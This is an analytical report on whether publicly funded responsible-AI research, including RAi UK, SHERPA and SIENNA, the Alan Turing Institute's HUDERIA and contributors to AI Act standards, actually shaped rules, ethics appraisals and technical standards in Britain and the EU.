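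RAi UK's record contains no clear case of a project changing a rule. The closest is a University of Birmingham project whose researchers worked to strengthen protection of fundamental rights in the European standards that will support the AI Act. RAi UK calls this influence "conditional" because it depends on what the published standards contain.

Another project, AEGIS, reports that its research led to a voluntary standard, published by the engineering body IEEE in 2024, on AI that imitates empathy. But RAi UK funded AEGIS through its international grants, which began only in February 2024. Standards usually take years to write, so the grant may have helped to finish this one but is unlikely to have led to it.

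The strongest claim in RAi UK's annual report is that AdSoLve's toolkit, piloted by three NHS trusts, reduced "identified demographic bias" in diagnostic AI tools by 15% and raised clinicians' confidence in the tools' results by 20%. If that is right, the project changed AI systems themselves, which is impact in the strict sense. But RAi UK doesn't give the number of tools, the measure of bias or any comparison with trusts that lacked the toolkit. A 15% reduction could mean that the number of disparities testers flagged fell from 20 to 17, which might be chance. Greater confidence is an improvement only if the tools' results are reliable. The result is worth a proper study and should carry little weight until there is one.

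Most of RAi UK's other reported results are about uptake. Its legal training courses have had over 56,000 views, and the Open University has adopted a teaching platform that one of its projects built. Its work also included an eight-week trial of ethics cards at the software firm Kainos.

### Comparable programmes in Britain, France and Germany

Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) was effectively RAi UK's predecessor. UKRI funded it with £33 million, and the University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* describes a central hub that coordinated six research groups. Researchers defined the problems, generally in broad terms. Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* describes one group that planned to influence lawmakers, developers, regulators and public opinion. The group hoped to shorten the certification of autonomous systems by working with outside partners,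 a goal that an evaluator could at least measure.

The published claims about TAS's results are much vaguer. In TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the impact director said the programme had shown how autonomous systems could improve lives and contribute to a productive economy. The team demonstrably outlasted the funding. The hub's director became chief executive of RAi UK, and its research director and head of operations also moved there. Keeping that expertise together is valuable, but UKRI paid for the next stage, so the continuity is little evidence of demand from industry or regulators.

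France gave companies a larger role in Confiance.ai, a state-backed programme that began in 2021. Manufacturers and research institutes worked together to develop methods for trustworthy AI in critical systems, and the industrial partners supplied test cases from their own operations. Some of this work also fed into technical standards. A new body, the European Trustworthy AI Association, now continues the work and maintains open-source tools and methods. According to RAi UK, which has joined the association, the founders include Air Liquide, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales. In RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the two organisations draw joint lessons from Confiance.ai and TAS.

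Companies' willingness to help run an association after a programme closes is better evidence of demand than any of TAS's own claims. These companies have an interest in shared tools that make AI acceptable to their customers and regulators. It is still weak evidence that products have changed, because a large company can join an association cheaply to make contacts or influence future standards. It would help to know which of the founders now use the tools on systems they sell. A drawback of the French model is that manufacturers choose the problems, which are therefore likely to concern reliability and certification, while job applicants and benefit claimants have no say.

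Germany's Certified AI project worked on ways to test AI systems, starting from what an inspector would need. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, part of Germany's network of applied research institutes, led the project with money from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Its partners included the national information security agency and the standards body DIN. In 2021 the institute published a catalogue of what to check when assessing an AI system. Any company or auditor can use the catalogue without the project's help, so it can remain useful after the project ends, but its users are hard to count.

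Britain has also tried giving regulators a role. In 2023 its technology ministry, DSIT, launched a grant competition on bias in AI, worth just over £465,000, with support from the data protection and equality regulators. Two years later, DSIT (2025) wrote that organisations still faced many challenges. For example, they need demographic data to detect bias, but collecting it raises legal and ethical problems. The ministry deserves credit for saying so, and a competition of that size could hardly have removed these obstacles.

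### Dependence on one funder

This kind of work can lose support quickly, as it did in the United States in 2025. In January President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had directed federal agencies to promote safe and trustworthy AI. In April the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science, announced that it was ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, and named diversity, equity and misinformation among the subjects affected. In June the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a narrower brief, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness.

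Not all of this was responsible AI research, and work on reliability or security was less exposed than work on discrimination. A federal court also ordered agencies to restore some grants to University of California researchers. But studies of bias in AI often use the vocabulary that the NSF singled out, so a change of political priorities could end a project whatever the quality of its results. Cancellations also distort the evidence of impact, because a project that loses its grant halfway through may never release its tool or write its final report. A later count of impact would include it as a failure, even though the research was not the cause.

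RAi UK also depends heavily on its public funder, UKRI. Its researchers had recorded £1.9 million of further funding by August 2025, about 5% of what UKRI put in. The programme itself estimates at least £3 million, which is still under 10%. Some of this further funding may also come from UKRI, since Researchfish counts any new grant. If UKRI's priorities changed, most of the programme would have to stop. Work that other organisations already rely on would be more likely to survive, as in France, where companies had a reason to maintain the tools.

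### What an outside evaluation found

None of the figures above for RAi UK or TAS comes from an outside evaluator. An outside firm did evaluate the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a privately funded American programme. Four funders, including the investor Reid Hoffman and the Knight Foundation, raised $26 million for it, and between 2017 and 2022 it awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees. The foundation that managed the money hired the firm, Caribou Digital, and Etulain, Barry and Horváth published the evaluation in 2022, before most of the AI systems that now concern regulators existed.

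The evaluators reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed the grantees and interviewed 30 people connected with the Initiative. Nobody had written down at the start how the grants were meant to bring about change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct this afterwards. About a third of the grantees gave examples of informing companies or public bodies, and a quarter linked their work to explicit changes in policy or practice, including at Twitter, Google, Amazon and HSBC, and a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts. Seven grantees, who received 6% of the money, reported only outputs.

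Programmes seldom publish figures like that last one about themselves. The evaluators also took a random sample of 45 academic papers, of which a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. They found 21 AI products but little information about who used them, and could not always tell whether a product was still active.

The evaluation relied largely on what grantees said and had no comparison group, which would also limit an evaluation of a public programme. Some of the claims are thin. For example, one team took a Facebook post explaining why users see certain content as a sign that the company was paying attention to the team's questions. But companies were reluctant to say that a grantee had informed them, so Etulain and colleagues thought the effect on industry might be larger than reported. They advised future funders to decide at the start how to measure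 impact. RAi UK could still do some of this planning, since PROBabLE Futures runs until March 2028.

The quarter of grantees that claimed explicit changes is a poor benchmark for RAi UK, partly because the two programmes funded different things. Universities received 80% of the Initiative's money and advocacy groups 5%. Yet advocacy groups worked on the best-known public cases. The American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against face surveillance in Massachusetts, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation worked on a New York City law on police surveillance technology. Other people campaigned for these measures too, so they cannot be credited to the grants alone. But if a small share of the money contributed to much of the change in binding rules, it is probably because these groups could campaign for a specific law, which a research council would find hard to fund.

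## How two EU projects shaped the ethics rules for EU-funded AI research

Research projects can influence a rule more directly when their funder also writes it, as was the case with SHERPA and SIENNA, two Horizon 2020 projects on the ethics of new technologies. Their researchers helped the European Commission draft the questions about AI that Horizon Europe applicants must answer, then wrote guidance on how to deal with the issues behind those questions. Published documents show who did what and when, so this influence is easier to trace than most of RAi UK's policy claims. The documents contain much less evidence about whether the questions have changed any AI system.

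### Two projects with shared partners

SIENNA ran from October 2017 to March 2021 with a budget of just under €4 million, according to Rodrigues, Resseguier and colleagues' *Sustainability plan* (2021), the project's plan for continuing after its grant ended. The money came from the Science with and for Society funding line and covered human genomics, human enhancement (technology that extends people's abilities) and AI with robotics, so only part of it went to AI. Philip Brey of the University of Twente in the Netherlands coordinated the project. His partners included Uppsala University, the consultancy Trilateral Research, the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights and the office of EUREC, a network of research ethics committees.

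SHERPA ran from 2018 to 2021 and dealt only with AI and big data. Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University in Britain led it. The project produced ten case studies, a large online survey and guidelines for developers, and CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* also lists teaching material and a report on options for regulation. Twente, Trilateral and EUREC worked on both SHERPA and SIENNA, which made it easy for SIENNA to develop SHERPA's guidelines further.

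Rodrigues and colleagues had good reason to present SIENNA's legacy favourably, but they admitted weaknesses. They thought the consortium had too few engineers and companies, and that its grant agreement put too little emphasis on influencing policy. They also worried that nobody would maintain the results after the project closed.

### Ethics by design, applied to a loan system

Ethics by design means building ethical requirements into an AI system during development, so that developers don't have to repair it after launch. It starts from six principles: respect for human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability with human oversight. In *Ethics by design and research ethics for artificial intelligence*, a SHERPA report, Jansen, Henschke and colleagues (2021) explain how developers turn each principle into tasks. For fairness, for example,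 developers require that the system have no unfair bias, and so they screen the data for bias. They fit that task into their usual way of working and pick a tool for it, such as a datasheet that records where a dataset came from.

*Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), the version that the Commission published, groups 63 tasks into six phases. It uses software that approves personal loans as an example of a system that must explain each decision. Suppose a university and a bank win an EU grant to build such software.

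The team starts with the system's objectives. Software that refused loans with no human oversight or means of redress would break the principle of human agency, so the team decides that the software will only make recommendations and a loan officer will make the decisions. It also asks borrowers what worries them. When setting the requirements, the team chooses a simpler model because some deep learning techniques are hard to explain. It also assesses the ethical risks and names the person responsible for each later task. In the high-level design, the team adds a log of every recommendation, a way for the officer to override the software and a route for complaints.

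In the fourth phase, which covers data, Dainow and Brey tell developers to assume that any data are biased or incomplete until proven otherwise. The bank's old lending records may reflect the prejudices of earlier loan officers, so the team tests and corrects the records and documents its changes. During detailed design, the team can check the model by changing only an applicant's sex and seeing whether the recommendation changes. In the last phase, the team checks whether borrowers and loan officers understand the software's explanations. If the system fails an ethical requirement, the team must treat the failure as seriously as a bug and fix it before calling the system finished.

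The method is specific about what to check but much less specific about what result is good enough. Suppose the software recommends loans for 60% of men and 52% of women. Dainow and Brey set no limit for such a gap, and they don't choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates, which can conflict. Two conscientious teams could complete all 63 tasks and build systems that treat the same applicant differently. The method leaves these choices open partly because it is meant to fit every kind of AI, from loan software to farm robots.

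### From project reports to the Commission's guidance

The Commission was interested in the idea before the method existed. In its 2018 plan for AI, it promised to bring "ethics by design" into calls for research proposals, according to the European Court of Auditors. In April 2019 the HLEG, the Commission's expert group, published its ethics guidelines. SHERPA produced guidelines for developers the same year, and SIENNA reworked them into the method described above.

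SHERPA then wrote a short recommendation, *Ethics by Design*, telling the Commission's research department what to do with this work. The project warned that researchers lacked guidance on AI and that the EU risked funding systems that would damage human rights. It asked for training and for a requirement on the ethical use of AI in Horizon Europe's self-assessment form.

Rodrigues and colleagues report that the Commission invited SIENNA to provide guidance for its ethics review, and that the project trained Commission staff in ethics by design on 4 March 2021 and outside ethics experts the next day. On 5 March the Commission also published the first version of its guide for applicants, *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), which has a section on AI. The guidance by Dainow and Brey followed in November. According to its introduction, it is based on the work of the HLEG, SHERPA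 and SIENNA.

The Commission's version keeps SIENNA's principles, levels and phases, with small changes of wording. The application form took much less. SIENNA had drafted 27 research ethics guidelines for AI, while Jansen and colleagues list only five distinct questions in the form. Applicants have to say whether their AI could:

- discriminate against or stigmatise people
- interact with, replace or influence human decisions
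- harm society or the environment
- form part of a weapon
- raise any other ethical issue, such as deception or addiction

Four of the seven outside writers and reviewers of the ethics rules came from SHERPA or SIENNA. The two writers, Dainow and Brey, belonged to SIENNA, and Brey had also co-written SHERPA's guidelines. Two of the five reviewers were Stahl and Laurence Brooks, who wrote several of SHERPA's papers. A third, Iñigo de Miguel Beriain, came from PANELFIT, a sister project on the ethics and law of computing research. A fourth, Gemma Galdon Clavell, founded Eticas, which had criticised how the EU funds AI.

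This overlap strengthens the claim that the projects influenced the guidance, since the researchers hardly needed to persuade anyone to read their reports. It also makes the guidance a weaker endorsement of the method, because most of the people who judged the method had helped develop it or worked close to it. The Commission may not have had much choice. Jansen and colleagues knew of no other fully developed method specific to AI, and the IEEE standard they discuss on ethical concerns in system design covers technical systems in general.

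Without the two projects, the Commission would probably still have asked applicants about AI. It had promised to in 2018, and it already had the HLEG's guidelines to draw questions from. But in 2021 it probably would not have had a set of tasks for each phase of development or people ready to train its reviewers.

### How the ethics appraisal works in 2026

The EU checks the ethics of a Horizon Europe project in several stages, starting with a table of ethics issues. Applicants answer yes or no to questions in nine categories, including human embryos and AI, and to another question about potential misuse of results. Karatzas (2022), a Commission official, marked AI as a new entry in the table. The AI category covers projects that only use AI as well as those that build it.

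An applicant who answers yes to any question must write a self-assessment explaining the issues the project raises, how the team will deal with them and how it will comply with the law. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) puts the limit for each of the self-assessment's two sections at 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for all ethics issues together. Few applicants could describe 63 tasks in that space, though they can add an annex.

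Independent experts then screen the proposal, during or shortly after the scientific evaluation. They read the whole proposal, so an applicant who wrongly answers no to the AI questions may still have to address the issues those questions cover. The experts can clear the proposal, clear it with conditions or send it for a full ethics assessment. They reserve full assessments for serious or complex issues, which include profiling people and some AI that works alongside humans. The loan project would be a likely candidate for a full assessment.

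At least four outside experts carry out the assessment, according to *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a set of Commission slides (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026). They can ask for more information or set requirements, such as appointing an independent ethics adviser. The Commission writes these requirements into the grant agreement, and the project has to meet them like any other promised result. The procedure is designed to make rejection rare. The experts can declare a proposal ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which they hold only when they cannot find suitable requirements.

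Once the project is running, the Commission can order an ethics check, review or audit, again with independent experts. If the earlier experts had asked the loan team for a bias report, the new experts could find out whether the report exists and whether the team acted on it.

### How binding the rules are

Some parts of the system bind researchers more than others. The self-assessment is compulsory under the Horizon Europe regulation and becomes part of the grant agreement. In the July 2021 edition of its guide, the European Commission warns applicants that what they write in the self-assessment may create binding obligations. If the loan team promises that a human will review every refusal, the Commission can hold the team to that promise.

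Ethics by design is voluntary. Dainow and Brey's text includes notices that it is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations for researchers. But the applicants' guide recommends the method for highly innovative work, and the University of Ljubljana quotes a standard clause under which grant holders "must follow the guidance provided" in that guide. A team that ignored the method would therefore probably have to show that it had dealt with the same issues in another way.

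The auditors judged that the Commission had only partly kept its 2018 promise. It had set no rules on ethical AI in Horizon 2020, and under Horizon Europe it required information from applicants but did not adopt the experts' guidance as its own. The auditors also found that the HLEG's guidelines did not bind the Commission when it managed EU funds. Their criticism is fair, though a voluntary method lets teams use a better approach if they know one.

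The published version still contains two stray remarks that look like reviewers' comments, which also suggests that the Commission did not treat the document as law. In one, the writer asks whether to add requirements on data trusts, bodies that manage data on other people's behalf.

ALTAI, the HLEG's self-assessment questionnaire for AI, has a smaller role in the appraisal and is not compulsory. According to the European Society of Endocrinology's *Artificial intelligence*, the Commission "strongly encourages" grant holders to use it to detect and address problems until the AI Act enters into force. The Act entered into force in 2024, but in April 2026 the University of Ljubljana was still sending applicants to the July 2021 edition of the guide. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commission updated its separate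 guidelines on the use of generative AI in research.

Technical robustness, meaning how reliably a system works and withstands errors or attack, may be the most important gap. It is one of the HLEG's seven requirements but not one of the six principles of ethics by design, although Dainow and Brey do cover physical safety and data quality. This mattered less when applicants had to discuss robustness in the scientific part of a proposal. In 2025, applicants for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships no longer had to do so, according to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions blog (2025), though they still declare AI in the ethics section. A fellowship project with unreliable AI can now pass review more easily unless an ethics expert raises the matter.

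### Whether the appraisal changes projects

The Commission could answer this question better than anyone, because it holds the self-assessments, the experts' reports and the requirements in the grant agreements. But its public material mostly describes procedure. Fernandez-Ranada's slides explain each possible outcome but give no figures for how many AI proposals the experts flagged, sent to assessment or cleared on conditions. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the system catches many bad designs or approves everything.

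The evidence on ethics by design is also thin. In October 2021 Jansen and colleagues wrote that the method had so far been little used in practice. They expected several obstacles, including resistance from developers and the need to train them. SHERPA ran two courses for would-be applicants that month. Of the 140 people who registered, 70 attended, but the attendance figures don't show what they did afterwards.

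The appraisal could plausibly change projects because experts examine the plan before the work starts, when changes are easy to make, and the Commission can enforce what they require. This gives it much more leverage than most ethics toolkits have. But the ethics review is separate from the scientific evaluation, so a careful self-assessment may save time later without making the proposal more likely to win. An applicant might reasonably copy the recommended tasks into the form, name an ethics adviser and build the same system as before.

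An evaluator could test this with existing records by taking 100 funded AI projects, noting each requirement that experts imposed, and comparing the design in the proposal with the system at the end of the grant. Projects that narrowly avoided a full assessment would make a useful comparison group. The study would have to separate requirements that altered the AI from those that only produced another document. For example, a new consent form changes things for research participants without changing how a loan model treats borrowers.

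SIENNA's whole budget was about 0.3% of the €1.4 billion that the auditors counted in EU spending on AI research in 2021 and 2022, so its guidance could have justified the cost by making those projects even slightly better. The low cost does not show that the guidance had any effect, but it is a reason to measure whether it did.

### The funder as user

SHERPA and SIENNA influenced the rules largely because their funder needed what they were producing. The Commission's research department had to prepare forms for a new programme starting in 2021 and had few ready answers on AI. It could add questions to its own application form without a vote in Parliament or the agreement of companies. The projects also finished at the right time, and their staff already knew the officials. By contrast, a project such as FINDHR has to persuade recruitment firms, which have their own priorities and can ignore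 it.

The rules apply only to work that the EU funds. This includes more than university research, since companies also win Horizon Europe grants and the applicants' guide also covers Digital Europe and the European Defence Fund. Some engineers may carry the habits they learn on a grant into commercial work. But the bank in the loan project could build its next system with its own money, without filling in the form.

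There are a few signs of wider use. *How to complete ethics self assessment* (2026), a guide from Eureka, an international network that funds research by companies, has nearly the same title as the Commission's guide and includes information on the AI Act. But Eureka also runs programmes with Horizon Europe money, so its guide may be another result of EU funding. The clearest sign of use outside EU grants is *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), a paper from the European AI ethics forum AI4People, whose definition of ethics by design follows the Commission's document. This shows that the idea has spread, but not that any company has used it to build a system.

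## Funded research in laws, treaties and technical standards

A recruitment company that never applies for an EU grant still has to follow the AI Act, and will probably use the related technical standards and guidance. A funded project could therefore affect far more software by shaping these texts than by persuading companies one at a time. Publicly funded people shaped some of these texts, but mostly at the invitation of governments and seldom through grant-funded research projects.

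### From the expert group to the AI Act

The best-documented route into the AI Act began with the HLEG. Its 52 experts started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system reaches its results. They turned these into seven requirements, revised their draft after more than 500 comments, and published the guidelines in April 2019. More than 350 organisations then tested a questionnaire based on the requirements, and the group published the final version as ALTAI in July 2020.

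The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), its official case for the AI Act, proposes five requirements for high-risk AI, such as recruitment software, and describes them as "derived from" the HLEG's guidelines. The table shows where each of the HLEG's seven requirements ended up in the final Act. Articles 9 to 15 kept their numbers and subjects from the 2021 proposal.

| HLEG requirement (2019) | Matching articles of the AI Act | What changed |
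|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, human oversight | A close match on oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; Article 9, risk management | A close match |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, data governance | The Commission left privacy to data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 13, information for the organisation using the system; Article 50, telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | Most of the information goes to the user organisation, and less to the people it judges |
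| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, checking data for bias | A broad aim became a duty about data |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No binding requirement for high-risk AI; Article 95 encourages voluntary codes | The Commission judged it too vague for a law |
| Accountability | Articles 11 and 12, documentation and logs; Article 17, quality management | A principle became a set of records and procedures |

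The reasons the officials gave are better evidence of influence than the words "derived from", which are easy to add. The officials had evidently worked from the HLEG's list, because they went through it and a similar one from the European Parliament and explained what they had dropped. They said that environmental and social well-being would have been too hard to put into practice, and that privacy already had its own laws.

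The HLEG also recommended a ban on social scoring, in which a public authority rates people's trustworthiness from their behaviour and treats them worse as a result. The Commission included a ban in its proposal, but noted that more than 60 NGOs and the Parliament had also asked for one, so the HLEG was only one of several influences.

ALTAI itself had much less visible influence. Officials mentioned it as a possible basis for self-assessment under a voluntary labelling scheme, which they rejected in favour of binding rules for high-risk AI.

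The European Union's final AI Act names the guidelines in Recital 27. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties of their own, and this one describes the HLEG's seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to write six of the seven into the Act's articles as general principles for all AI systems, but the negotiators settled on the recital.

### Other explanations for the Act

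The Commission modelled most of the Act's legal structure on the EU's product safety rules for goods such as machinery. Under those rules, a manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements before selling it, and national inspectors police the market afterwards. The HLEG's guidelines were voluntary and had no such system.

Several of the requirements also have older precedents. Makers of medical devices already had to manage risks and keep technical documentation, and data protection law gave people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. The Commission described the five requirements as current practice for many diligent companies. If so, the articles will mostly change the behaviour of less careful firms.

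The Act exists mainly because of politics. The EU's heads of government called for urgency on AI in 2017, before the HLEG existed, and the Parliament asked for legislation in October 2020. The Parliament's list of requirements overlaps with the HLEG's, but the Parliament wrote its list eighteen months after the HLEG's guidelines came out, so the overlap is weak evidence that any sensible group would have produced something similar.

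The Commission also held a public consultation in 2020 that received more than 1,200 replies. Between 55% and 63% of respondents rated each proposed requirement very important. This support probably made the requirements easier to defend, but the Commission had already chosen the items on the questionnaire, so the list did not come from the consultation.

Lobbying is harder to assess because a consultation shows only its public side. Some of the Commission's choices fit what companies said they wanted. Most large businesses and 51% of small ones favoured limiting new duties to high-risk AI, while most civil society organisations did not. The Commission chose the narrower scope. It also declined to ban facial recognition in public places outright, though 55.4% of the citizens who replied favoured such a ban. These choices determined who would have to follow the requirements, which matters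 as much as the content of the requirements.

Parts of the final Act can't be traced to the HLEG's guidelines. In 2021 the Commission turned down the NGOs' request to ban predictive policing, yet the final text bans some forms of it. Lawmakers also required some users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights, and added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These changes came out of negotiations between the Parliament and national governments.

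Without the HLEG, the EU would very probably still have passed an AI law based on product safety rules, but it is less clear that human oversight and data quality would each have had an article. The HLEG's guidelines gave officials a list that companies and campaigners had already commented on, which probably determined the topics of the requirements. This effect on a binding rule is the strongest in this section, but it came from an appointed group rather than a funded research project.

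### Research grants and the AI Act

The Commission's explanation of where the five requirements came from cites the HLEG, the OECD, the G20 group of large economies, the Council of Europe, an American executive order and the Parliament. It mentions no Horizon project, and neither does Recital 27. The explanation is heavily footnoted, so a project that had directly shaped the requirements would probably appear in it.

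The main research supporting the EU's AI Act was done under a contract, not a grant. Outside experts, including staff of the consultancy Wavestone, wrote the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) for the department drafting the law. A contract like this lets officials choose the questions and the deadline. A research consortium usually picks its own questions several years earlier, and they may no longer be the right ones when officials start writing.

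Grant-funded research may well have entered the Act indirectly, through academics on the HLEG or through the hundreds of comments on the group's draft guidelines. Somebody could test this by comparing the first draft with the final version and looking for changes that a funded project had asked for. SHERPA and SIENNA can show that they influenced the Commission's form for grant applicants, but that form and the Act both drew on the HLEG's work, so similarities between them don't show that the two projects influenced the Act.

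To decide which uses of AI the Act should treat as high-risk, officials started from 132 examples in a draft report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, then screened them for the likelihood and severity of harm. The people who had compiled the examples for a technical committee therefore helped determine which uses officials considered for the law.

### The Council of Europe's assessment method

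The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has a stronger claim to have written an official text, HUDERIA. This is a method for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was adopted by the Council of Europe, an international human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements for assessing an AI system, starting with a context-based risk analysis. If a city were considering software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, its staff would first describe the system and the people it could affect. They would then look for risk factors in where the city will use the software, how the developers built it and how staff will run it. They would also map the rights at stake and rate each potential harm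 by its probability and severity. Severity covers how serious the harm is, how many people and which groups it affects, and whether it is reversible. For example, the city might find it easier to restore a wrongly stopped payment than to reverse an eviction that followed.

This first analysis determines how thorough the later steps should be. It can also lead the city to conclude that AI is the wrong tool, something few ethics checklists encourage. If the city goes ahead, it consults claimants and others with a stake, carries out a detailed assessment, and writes a plan for preventing harm and giving people a remedy.

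The Council of Europe's account of the method's origin supports the Institute's claim. A working group of the Council's first AI committee, which met from 2019 to 2021, asked the Institute to prepare the original proposal. According to a presentation by the Council of Europe (2024), the Institute then advised its staff and experts on the drafting in 2022 and 2023. The four elements that the Council adopted also correspond to the preliminary context-based risk assessment, stakeholder engagement process, impact assessment and impact mitigation plan in the Institute's proposal.

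Queen Mary University of London says its own researchers, governments and civil society organisations also contributed. Still, few funded researchers can show, as the Institute can, that they were commissioned to write a draft and that the adopted text kept its structure. The Institute depends heavily on public research money, so this is a fair example of public funding leading to an official document.

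However, the Council states that HUDERIA "does not have legal effect", and it is not an aid to interpreting the Council's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention. In January 2023 the committee that took over the work decided to separate binding duties from guidance. Governments that join the treaty must have some way of managing risks and impacts, and HUDERIA is one method they may use, in whole or in part. The binding duty could have existed without the Institute's work, since a treaty can require risk assessment without recommending a method.

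The committee adopted the method on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, approved it in February 2025. A year later the ministers approved the first part of a more detailed model, mainly lists of risk factors and sensitive areas. The Council published the method and this first part together in April 2026, with a section on roles and responsibilities still to come.

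LexBlog, a legal news site, lists sixteen signatories to the treaty, including the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan. A signature alone doesn't bind a country to the treaty's duties, and no signatory has to use HUDERIA. The Council ran a pilot programme in 2024. In June 2025 it launched a training academy and an online platform, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*. It is unclear whether any government has since used the method to change or reject a system. Under the strict definition, HUDERIA has been taken up by an international organisation but has no demonstrated impact so far.

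The Alan Turing Institute's work for the British public sector has left less evidence of its effects. The Institute lists among its impacts a guide to explaining decisions made with AI, which it wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Organisations have more reason to read guidance from a body that can fine them than from a university, but it would take complaints, audits or interviews to show that their explanations improved. The Institute also reports contributing to a data charter for the London borough of Camden, on which residents were consulted. Most other entries on its impact page are survey results, such as how many Premier League footballers receive abuse on Twitter, or announcements of papers.

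### How standards give the AI Act its detail

The AI Act sets goals and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. For example, the Act requires makers of recruitment software to examine their data for bias, and a standard can describe how. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but if the Commission has listed it in the EU's *Official Journal*, those that do get a presumption of conformity, which means regulators start by assuming they have met the matching legal requirement. Most companies will want that protection, so a researcher who gets one good sentence into such a standard might affect more products than any toolkit does.

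The process has several steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies. It did this for AI in 2023 and revised the request in 2025. The European Commission ties the standards to Articles 9 to 15, among others.
2. A joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. The committee, JTC 21, dates from June 2021, and national standards bodies appoint its experts.
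3. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the result against the Act and decides whether to list it.

The work takes years, which limits who can take part. Companies that sell AI can treat it as a business expense, but an academic who attends meetings every month gets little credit from their university, and a small charity may not have the staff.

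The EU funds four organisations that represent particular interests in standards work. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission gave their average yearly grants: €1.65 million for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions, or about €4.2 million in total. The grants cover standards of every kind, so only part of the money goes to AI. The small business organisation chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The consumer body, ANEC, has experts in every working group. The environmental group mostly monitors the work.

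EU research money also pays for individual experts through StandICT, a fellowship scheme that has run in successive editions since 2018. The previous edition set aside €2,925,000 for fellowships over three years, according to Fraunhofer ISI's *ICT Standardisation Observatory and Support Facility in Europe*. According to CORDIS, the current edition plans to fund more than 300 European experts. If its budget is similar, each would receive under €10,000 on average, enough for travel and a few weeks' work. The scheme covers all digital technology, but its spring 2026 round put particular emphasis on AI and high-risk systems, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *StandICT Open Call 2*.

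StandICT lists one of its fellows as convenor for EN 18286, the first standard written for the AI Act. This is a direct link between EU research money and a text with legal consequences, but it is easy to overstate. A convenor chairs the discussion and does not decide the content alone. The fellow might have done the work without a grant, since his national body had to appoint him first. Paying for an expert's time is also different from putting a research finding into a standard.

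One fellow who worked on the cybersecurity standard reported to StandICT that the group's mix of backgrounds slowed the work, as did the need to coordinate with several other committees. The EU presumably wants that mix, since it pays consumer groups and trade unions to attend.

### Who writes the standards

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work. Citing a March 2025 questionnaire, the Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The Commission has no official figures of its own.

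The questionnaire is useful but doesn't settle the dispute. Its categories combine charities with independent experts, some of whom may advise companies. A headcount also counts a consultant who drafts every week and a professor who attends twice a year equally. The Commission defended a strong role for industry, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. That argument is reasonable for a standard on testing accuracy but weaker for deciding how much bias is acceptable, where job applicants have as much at stake as vendors.

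The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The rules that prompted the complaint still make it hard to trace research into standards, because outsiders can't look up who proposed a clause. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within participating bodies. Their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent, except for information in official minutes. The Commission told the campaigners that it held no record of the experts' affiliations.

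Confidential records limit how well national programmes can prove that they influenced technical standards. Confiance.ai in France and the University of Birmingham project funded by RAi UK both worked to shape such standards. An evaluator could check whether either succeeded by comparing the programme's recommendations, the draft sent out for public enquiry and the final standard, all of which are public. If a distinctive recommendation appeared in the final standard but not in the draft, the programme would have a good claim to have influenced it. If the recommendation was already in the draft, the evaluator would need the confidential record to find out how it got there.

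### The first standard and the postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the EU AI Act. It covers quality management systems, the procedures, responsibilities and records a company uses to keep its products within the law. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the *Official Journal* published the Commission's decision to list it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

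The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, although doing so could have saved time. It refused because the standard's objectives and idea of risk differed from those of the Act, which is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The decision matters for ethics work because a company can manage AI risks well from its own point of view, avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity, while people outside it still suffer harm.

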